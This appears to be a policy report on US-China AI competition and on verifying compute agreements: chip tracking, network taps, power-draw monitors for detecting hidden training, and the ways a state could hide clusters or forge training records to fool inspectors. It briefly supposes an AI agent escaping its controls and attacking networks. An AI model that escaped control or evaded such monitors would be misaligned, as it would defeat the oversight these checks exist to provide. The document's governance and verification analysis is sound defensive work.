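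Developers find it just as hard to say how much AI is speeding up their own work. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said a major factor in the company's recent gains was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build its successors.

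Both statements could be true. AI's contribution may have grown in the weeks between them. AI could also be doing a large share of the work while overall progress stays steady, if each advance is harder than the last and progress would have slowed without AI. Or the company and Kavukcuoglu may have defined AI's contribution differently. An executive also has reason to impress customers and investors. A foreign government that relied on these statements would have had to revise its view of Google's progress sharply within two months, even though nothing important may have changed.

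### Whether China's leaders want superintelligence

Intentions are harder still to observe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly in order to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. A country that builds data centres as fast as it can may therefore not be racing, since it could want them for economic growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that such a race was under way, although many American advocates of racing assumed that China was racing or soon would be.

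Those who think China's leaders seek AGI or superintelligence can point to official plans. In 2017 the government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often use "artificial general intelligence" for this term, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. Some company leaders are more explicit. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive laid out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. They don't speak for the party, though it has considerable power over both companies.

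The main evidence on the other side is the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which is about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Its targets are more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it has no target for superintelligence. China has also bought fewer American chips than it could. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China can buy with a licence. He thought this was because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he judged it to be many years behind.

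A government that expected a decisive contest within two years would probably buy every good chip it could get. One that expected a longer contest might accept a few slow years to avoid depending on its rival. The missing chip orders are therefore better evidence of China's timetable than of its final aim. Overall, the evidence fits a leadership that wants a strong AI industry and is leaving its companies free to attempt more. It fits an all-out national project less well, although a secret project would leave fewer traces. Chinese leaders could also change their minds quickly if they came to believe that superintelligence was near.

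Chinese officials have to make the same judgement about the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a congressional commission that recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and an official AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Even an offer to talk can look hostile. When the Trump administration sought discussions on AI in 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said the administration feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

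How much this dispute should affect policy depends on whether a state would race regardless of what its rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, think racing is too dangerous for a state to choose it regardless. If they are right, the rival's aims matter a great deal, and assuming that the rival will race may help cause it to race.

### Deterring a rival's project by threatening sabotage

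In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of restraint that does not rely on good intentions. They argue that a great power would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whatever the rival promised, and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, neither side would try to gain such control. They call this stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

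The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying on the project and then have an insider secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and eventually bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make these steps clear to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

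David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubts that rivals would see the danger in time. The proposal treats the point at which AI takes over AI research as a line that no state should cross. Rivals might not notice a state crossing it, because the same chips in the same building would be doing different work, and they could have little time left once they did. If a state needed a year after that point to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival took five months to confirm what was happening and two to act, the rival would have five months to spare. But if AI tripled the pace of research, the year would shrink to four months, and the state would gain its advantage before the rival had confirmed what was happening.

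Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that large AI projects are hard to hide from intelligence agencies and that a threat can deter even if nobody can say exactly what would trigger it. The first point is fairly convincing today, since such projects employ many people and have had weak security. But companies have strong reasons to improve security, including the fear of model theft, and each improvement would also make it harder for a rival to tell whether it needed to act.

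A state that will act on suspicion doesn't need such timely intelligence, but, as in the models of preventive war, it will attack more projects that pose no threat. Secretly spoiling such a project's training run would be a much smaller mistake than invading, provided that the victim did not retaliate. The victim might also mistake the sabotage for an ordinary technical failure and so not learn that it should stop.

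### The calls to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for *pacing the frontier*, which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require. The emphasis on tools makes sense, because a company that agreed to slow down would currently have to guess from the kinds of evidence described above whether its rivals had slowed down too.

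Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that already lead. Those companies' support for intervention is consistent with that explanation, since a leader gains more than a newcomer from rules that slow everyone. It is also consistent with a sincere wish to slow down, but only if rivals do too. Anthropic's release of a record-setting model in November doesn't show which motive is right, because a company with either motive would have released it. A company's decision to accept outside monitoring of its internal models before its rivals did would be more informative, because the company could lose something by doing so.

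### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After a summit in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI with the United States, which at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first dialogue had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

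That week Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and each government published an account of the results. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for incidents involving AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

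"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so an agreement to discuss it is no sign that either government plans to build AI that far exceeds human ability.

Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security, but the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear how serious an incident would have to be, or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

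On 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the US-China dialogue on AI would include sharing methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

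The leaders met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than a statement by Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In AsiaOne's report of his remarks, Bessent did not mention the incident channel or the exchange of testing methods.

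Trump's and Xi's public positions on AI remained far apart. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

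### Why an alert channel is not verification

An alert channel carries only what the sender chooses to report. It could be valuable if, for example, an American company's AI agent escaped its controls and began attacking Chinese computer networks. A prompt warning would help China defend itself and might persuade it that the attack was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so China would need other evidence, such as records of what the agent had done, to distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack.

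The absence of alerts proves even less, because a rival may conceal an incident. Verification would require a check that does not depend on the rival's willingness to report. Neither the channel nor the promise about military decisions includes one, and satellite images can't show whether an officer or a program chose a target.

A communication channel can still become useful for verification later. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to prevent misunderstandings. The centers later carried the notices that arms control treaties required, including those under New START, and inspectors and satellites could then check these notices.

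## How compliance with AI agreements could be checked

Verifying an AI agreement would require evidence that does not depend on a rival's word. US Vice President JD Vance described the problem when an interviewer asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) argues for tamper-evident records and cryptographic proof. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that developers' self-reports cannot replace outside checks.

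Several research groups have designed ways to collect such evidence, and have described how equipment and inspectors could work together and how a cheat might evade them. No government has used such a system on a rival, so the papers' claims about feasibility and timing are expert judgements. The most detailed of these papers is the 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues, which draws on published research and 18 interviews with specialists.

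*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concluded that, after substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI development would be no worse than those already overcome in verifying nuclear treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examined ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres and sorted them by how much access or special hardware each needs.

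### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips, because large AI projects need thousands of them and the chips have few other uses. Algorithms and data are harder to track because they fit on a disk, and electricity is harder to track because it powers everything else too. Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Owners would declare where their chips are and what they are doing, and inspectors would check that the declarations are true and complete.

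A developer could lie about a training run, or describe a forbidden run honestly and hope that nobody notices it breaks the rules. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that the declared work happened as described and that it meets the rules. They also have to confirm that known data centres ran no undeclared large jobs and that no large cluster is hidden elsewhere.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations and 90% of secret jobs in known data centres, but only 30% of hidden clusters. If the government hides a cluster, it faces a 30% chance of detection, however good the checks on declared work become.

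### Six layers of verification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools. Baker and colleagues describe six *layers* of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job if fully developed:

| Layer | What it checks | What is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
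| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip computed | Chips that can withstand tampering by a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | A method of proving from the data that only the declared work took place |
| Analogue sensors | Whether power use and similar readings fit the declared work | Accurate estimates of computing from the readings, and tests for forged records |
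| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Evidence that they work against a small, loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Evidence that they work against prepared liars |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, orders and plans | Evidence that other states can check |

The chip features already exist in a basic form. *Secure boot* prevents a chip from starting without approved system software, which could then sign a record of the code and data used to produce each result. *Confidential Computing* lets an inspector run an agreed test on a secret model and receive only the answer. Nvidia's H100 and some newer chips have this feature, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried such tests with Anthropic.

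An inspector could not yet rely on these features against a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost roughly $120 billion.

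Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing data centres. One such device, a network tap, copies some of the data that chips exchange. A single tap between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to take random samples. Taps between chips would reveal more, but would require changes to proprietary connections that manufacturers package closely with the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes combining taps with records the developer commits to in advance. Inspectors would check random samples of both on computers with no outside connection.

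Analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power and heat, reveal less than taps but are easier to install. Laboratory trials have only begun to measure how well either method performs. The monitored state must also be sure that the devices are not being used to spy, so both sides would inspect the designs and take random samples apart, much as they would with the boxes for checking warheads.

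The other layers rely on people, and large AI projects involve many of them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported a violation. An employee could read the company's declarations there, out of sight of its representatives, and say whether they were true. Interviewers might catch other employees in a contradiction. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

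These methods may weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about a project. Intelligence agencies could still intercept messages or recruit a source, but smaller states would have to trust what the larger ones told them.

Several layers of verification help most if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, together they would miss one in eight. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and a hidden cluster would not be detected by the taps and sensors in declared data centres. Baker and colleagues call their layers largely independent, which seems too optimistic for a violation planned by a government.

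### Checking one rule from start to finish

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Inspectors check a data centre with 20,000 H100s every 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run at the threshold takes 6.9 million chip-hours, and the site has 43.2 million available between inspections.

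The owner declares its chips and one training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and says the rest of the chips' time went to answering customers' questions. It keeps the code, the training data and regular snapshots of the model on its own premises. Inspectors receive only a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that software calculates from the files. Any later change to the files would change the fingerprint, so the owner can't rewrite its records undetected after learning which parts the inspectors want to see.

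Inspectors then check the chips. An undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would need about 3,200 chips. If the owner had moved that many to a secret site, inspectors looking for 14 chips picked at random from the register would have a 91% chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras could catch an owner who returned the chips just before each visit.

It is harder to check that the declared work accounts for the chips' time. One of the formulas that Baker and colleagues propose is

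chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

where efficiency is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At 40% efficiency, the declared run explains 27.8 million chip-hours. If the owner's engineers secretly reached 50%, the run took only 22.2 million. The other 5.6 million would be enough, at the same efficiency, for an undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations.

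Inspectors could close this gap by assuming 50%. But an honest company that reached only 40% would set off a false alarm, because it could not explain 5.6 million chip-hours. More detailed power readings might distinguish the two cases. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping less efficient companies to improve, though a government might not want to help a rival use chips more efficiently.

Small percentage errors also add up across a country. If inspectors can account for chip use to within 5%, the uncertainty at this site is 2.2 million chip-hours, about a third of what a secret run needs. Across ten such sites, it is 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for three secret runs. Inspectors have the same problem at plants that process plutonium in bulk.

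Accounting also depends on the declared run having happened. To check, inspectors repeat parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. They load one snapshot of the model, run the declared code on the declared data up to the next snapshot, and see whether the result closely matches the recorded one. If the record has 1,000 segments, repeating ten takes 1% of the original run's computation. If the owner invented a quarter of the segments to cover a secret job, ten random checks have a 94% chance of including an invented one.

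A cleverer forger might join the records of older runs and present them as a new one. Ten checks would have only a 1% chance of finding a single join, so inspectors would need a test that takes little compute and can be run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. Inspectors could also help choose a random order for the training data and require the developer to follow it, since older records would not match that order. This works less well when a model generates its own training data as it learns, because nobody can fix the order in advance.

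Suppose two million chip-hours remain unexplained. Inspectors might first ask about broken or idle chips, then take more samples and interview the staff who ran them. If doubts remained, they could ask for tests that reveal more. A test that returns only yes or no reveals very little, while a few kilobytes of output could contain a valuable algorithm. Finally, inspectors could read the code and ask the owner to switch off some chips during the investigation. Each step exposes more or costs more, so suspicion could set off the cycle that Daley fears, in which doubt leads to demands for access, which then creates fear of spying.

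More frequent checks would leave more time to respond, but Baker and colleagues estimate that cost rises roughly in proportion to frequency, so checking every nine days instead of every 90 would cost about ten times as much.

### Looking for hidden chips

An agreement's threshold largely determines how hard it is to hide a violation. With the same assumptions, a secret 90-day run would need the following:

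| Threshold (operations) | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 48 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 480 MW |

Satellites have a good chance of finding a new site that uses 480 megawatts, but a large factory or military base could easily explain the use of five megawatts. The middle estimate is that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and about 2% of those would be enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

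*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for the buildings that house them. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register new ones as they leave. Finding the millions already sold would be much harder. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another computer answer in its place.

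### How soon, and with how much access

Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think governments could verify many agreements soon if they allowed enough access. Most of the technology they describe needs years of development, but in the meantime inspectors could count chips, install cameras and, if necessary, read code. They roughly estimate that physical inspections could be ready in less than a year, partial re-running in one to five years, and secure processors that monitor each chip in two to five.

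One of the quicker options is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, groups work on different data and repeatedly combine their corrections to the model's billions of numbers. A group answering written questions only has to receive and send text. If each exchange of corrections involves 200 gigabytes and the connection carries one megabyte a second, one exchange would take 2.3 days, and a run with 50,000 exchanges would take more than 300 years.

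Inspectors could check such limits without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think the limits could be ready within a year. However, the limits would hamper permitted services that use images or video, and new training methods could make them ineffective. If developers needed only one exchange for every 500 they need now, training the same model would take less than eight months.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford in July 2025, start from more pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover even secret military uses of AI. Their main estimates are:

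| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

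Harack and colleagues disagree with Scher and Thiergart about what is possible now, mainly because the two groups expect governments to accept different amounts of intrusion. Harack and colleagues' Oxford design would put special-purpose devices in data centres and send their evidence to a data centre that both sides had verified, where software would test it without revealing secrets. Building this system would take longer than assembling a team of inspectors, but governments are more likely to accept it for sensitive work.

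MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to report those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level, so a cluster that small would struggle to break the ban alone. A group of 128 chips could reach it in under eight months without connecting to any others. These thresholds would therefore require far more inspections than the scheme of Baker and colleagues, which starts at thousands of chips.

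The newest of these papers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, was published on 24 November and has both Chinese and Western authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They are more cautious about timing. They say that the methods vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and work with governments and industry.

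Joint research on verification methods could help rivals trust the tools used to check compliance. American and Chinese engineers who had tried to break the same device would have better reason to trust it than engineers who received it from the other side. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that verification methods may be particularly well suited to such cooperation. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

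Governments also have to decide what they want to verify. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, which develops verification tools and has an interest in selling them, asks governments and companies which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. An agreement limited to runs of 10²⁷ operations could probably begin with inspections, cameras and satellite images, but one that covered runs of 10²⁴ would need nearly every part of these designs to work.

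### Whether compute thresholds can keep up with better algorithms

A compute threshold becomes less effective as developers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years and a sixty-fourth as many in four. After two years, a secret project could train such a model in 90 days with about 400 H100s, and after four years with about 50. Faster chips would reduce the number needed further.

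Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each time they would have to inspect more sites and would have less room for error. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't stop a particular capability from spreading forever. They would use it to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do. If preparing those defences took too long, states could also limit chip manufacturing and costly experiments on new algorithms. This is a convincing case for a temporary agreement, but it gives little support for relying on a fixed threshold for decades.

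Compute is also an indirect measure of danger. A small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a large one trained to translate novels, and further training after the main run can add abilities with little additional compute. Inspectors could test the models directly, but Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluators are often unsure what to test for and how to bring out everything a model can do. Even if inspectors could verify perfectly that a company obeyed a rule, that would not show that the rule made anyone safer.

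### Research, small projects and military sites

MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict dangerous research as well as training. But a new algorithm can begin as an idea and a few small experiments, and a meter can't show whether a modest computing job is testing a banned idea. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of people with the skills for frontier AI or chip work. If many of them disappeared from public life at once, that might reveal a large secret project, but the tracking would intrude heavily on people who had done nothing wrong.

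Automation may make some research easier to detect, because automated researchers need chips. Compute accounting could reveal a large automated project even if it had too few human staff to make a whistleblower likely. But IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying those companies were close to fully automating AI research. If the employees are right, a verification system that takes five years to build could arrive too late, which is a good reason to start with inspections and staff interviews.

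Using a finished model is harder to police than training one, because a stolen copy may run on a handful of chips. Baker and colleagues do not claim to solve this, but they suggest that chip features and network taps might show that a model's files never leave monitored chips in readable form. This monitoring would have to begin before anyone copied the model, and it would not help with models that developers had already published.

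Military sites pose a different problem because the owner may refuse to let inspectors in. Harack and colleagues say that software could check secret work without showing it to a person, and they advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A military training run in a separate data centre could then follow the same rules as a commercial one. This seems workable for large training runs if the armed forces trust the equipment, but a state would still have to show that it had no hidden cluster on a closed base.

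AI on board a weapon is much harder to check because the device moves, its owner wants to hide how it works, and new software could change its behaviour after an inspection. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years of work. For now, agreements on large data centres look far more practical than detailed rules for drones.

### How verification could concentrate power

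Equipment that enforces an agreement can also give whoever controls it power over a country's computers. Engineers could design chips to stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. The body that issues the licences could then halt a forbidden training run, but it could also shut down computers in hospitals and businesses to win an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

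In a milder version of this proposal, the monitored state would issue its own licences from chips that the inspectors watch. The inspectors would learn of every licence but could not refuse one. This version gives up automatic enforcement but would probably be easier for a great power to accept.

Scher and Thiergart want chips in fewer places and countries so that inspectors have less to monitor. In response to worries about control, they point out that a company can own or rent chips in another country, as cloud customers already do. But the host country could still seize the chips or turn off the power. If an agreement put most chips in the United States and China, other countries would depend on those two, so the agreement would have to guarantee them access.

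Governments could also use the monitoring to spy on their own citizens, because stored records of how people use AI may include medical questions or political plans. Baker and colleagues would exempt small users, delete stored data after perhaps a few days, and limit what each test reveals. These safeguards depend on who runs the system. A neutral agency would have less reason than a rival government to steal secrets or sabotage equipment, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence services, which may be needed to find hidden chips.

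## Laboratory tests of AI monitoring methods

In 2026 engineers began to measure how well some of the proposed methods for monitoring AI work. Several can detect training with few mistakes on one chip or in a small server. The largest machines tested had eight chips, while a frontier training run uses thousands, so the methods are still far from proven in a real data centre.

### Recognising training from electricity use

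Most of the tested monitors are meant to distinguish training from *inference*, which is running a finished model to answer requests. In each step of training, a chip passes data through the model, works out how to correct the model's numbers, and then updates them. Inference only passes data through the model. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so it causes a brief dip in the chip's power use that inference does not produce.

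Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could detect this difference. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so it doesn't rely on the chip's software. Their 930 five-second recordings covered training and inference on 17 openly available language models, plus 25 other conditions, including an idle chip. A program classified each recording as AI training, AI inference or neither. Gargiulo and Kulp scored the program on models whose recordings had not been used to build it.

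Chips also have built-in sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a program that classifies a chip's work from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 chip-hours, on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop model to the B200 used in data centres. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. When the work was ordinary and undisguised, the program classified it correctly at least 99% of the time on a kind of chip it had not been trained on, so inspectors might not have to start again with each new chip.

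Collecting these readings takes almost no resources, but software under the owner's control reports them. A cloud company could rely on them to check its customers. Foreign inspectors could rely on them only if the chip had a tamper-resistant way of taking the readings, signed them, and ran only approved monitoring software. A clamp on the cables doesn't rely on the owner's software, but inspectors would need access to the cables of every chip they wanted to monitor.

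Both of these programs learned from examples of training, but the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learned only from examples of permitted work and flagged anything different. Kimpson used a similar probe to record 23.4 hours of current on one H200 while the chip ran a small language model. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. On the test day, the recordings also contained 188 complete stretches of undeclared training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The typical delay before an alarm was three seconds.

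Putting a probe on every chip at a large site would take a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter on the site's electricity supply could detect training instead. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Because the rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, the researchers used a sonar method for tracking a tone that changes in pitch. They found that a meter taking two readings a second would be fast enough, but they had no measurements from a real data centre and tested the method on simulated power use.

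The main results are below. The figures for Rahman and Tajdari and Kimpson include training that the researchers had tried to hide:

| Study | Training recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, one chip | 97% of all recordings classified correctly | Part of the remaining 3% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, up to eight chips | 98.9% | 3.1% of other work |
| Kimpson, one chip | All 188 stretches | One in 8.8 hours |
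| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site | At least 96% of five-minute periods | 1% of five-minute periods |

Accuracy generally falls when the monitored party tries to deceive the monitor, although doing so often makes the training slower or more expensive.

### What changes in a real data centre

In the laboratory, Kimpson's chip ran a single model with 168 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a company's commercial site might serve dozens of far larger models to customers whose requests change by the hour. The inspectors would have to record every permitted kind of work there, and Kimpson did not test how quickly that task grows.

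Gaps in these recordings can cause two different failures. When Kimpson's monitor had been trained only on recordings of the chip generating answers, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That monitor would be useless, but inspectors would at least know something was wrong.

In the second failure, the monitor never sounded an alarm. A monitor needs one set of recordings to learn what normal work looks like and another to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson left idle time out of the first set but included it in the second. Idle time then looked abnormal, which pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 stretches of training. Because it raised no false alarms either, it appeared to be working perfectly.

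Inspectors could catch this mistake by running some training themselves and checking that the monitor flags it. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training, while the working one flagged all of it. Inspectors would also need to spread their recordings over several days, because in a rough check, a monitor trained on a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

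A different weakness of the simulated site is that its main job uses nine-tenths of the power that goes to AI work, so the job's rhythm stands out. A secret run that used a tenth of a busy site's chips would presumably be harder to detect. Because the meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, other equipment with a similar cycle would also set it off. Recording the power use of a few real data centres, with their owners' consent, would show how common such equipment is.

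### How many false alarms a year of monitoring would bring

One alarm every 8.8 hours is about 1,000 a year for each chip. A data centre with 20,000 chips would have about 20 million a year, or 54,000 a day, which is too many for any inspectorate to investigate individually.

The estimate is very rough because it comes from a single alarm. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 5,500 false alarms a year for each chip. That alarm also came while the chip was idle. On the test day, Kimpson's monitor covered only 28 minutes of permitted inference without undeclared training mixed in. It raised no alarm, but that period is too short to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour.

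Inspectors could cope with a high rate of false alarms by ignoring isolated ones. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, about six of the 20,000 chips would be giving one at any moment. A secret run of 10²⁵ operations over 90 days would need roughly 3,200 chips at the speed assumed earlier, and most of them would raise alarms at the same time. Inspectors who responded only when several hundred chips raised alarms at once would miss little and would rarely respond to false alarms.

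This works only if the false alarms are independent. If the owner started a new service that the inspectors had not recorded, thousands of chips doing permitted work could set off the alarm together. In Kimpson's test, a monitor without recordings of prompt reading flagged every sample of it. The alarm means only that the work differs from what the owner declared, and Kimpson's monitor sounded almost constantly when the chip ran programs unrelated to AI.

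Collecting evidence for longer before raising an alarm also helps. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day of readings and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% a day. At that rate, an honest site would have a false alarm about once every three years, and 100 honest sites would have about 36 a year in total. That is a manageable number to investigate, and a one-day delay matters little when a training run lasts for months.

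The parties would still have to agree on how to respond to an alarm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay, warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation. But a party would be hard to deter from cheating if it could explain away every alarm as a fault. The essay recommends finding the common causes of false alarms before the system is used, and agreeing in advance on stages of investigation, each disclosing more than the last.

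### Checking that a declared run took place

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how far power readings can limit the amount of hidden computing. It has to assume that the owner's declared work really ran, because power readings cannot confirm this. To check, inspectors would have to repeat parts of the run and compare the results.

Comparing a repeated computation with the original is difficult because computers round numbers. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so they round at different points, and the results seldom match exactly, even when no one has cheated. The checker therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept.

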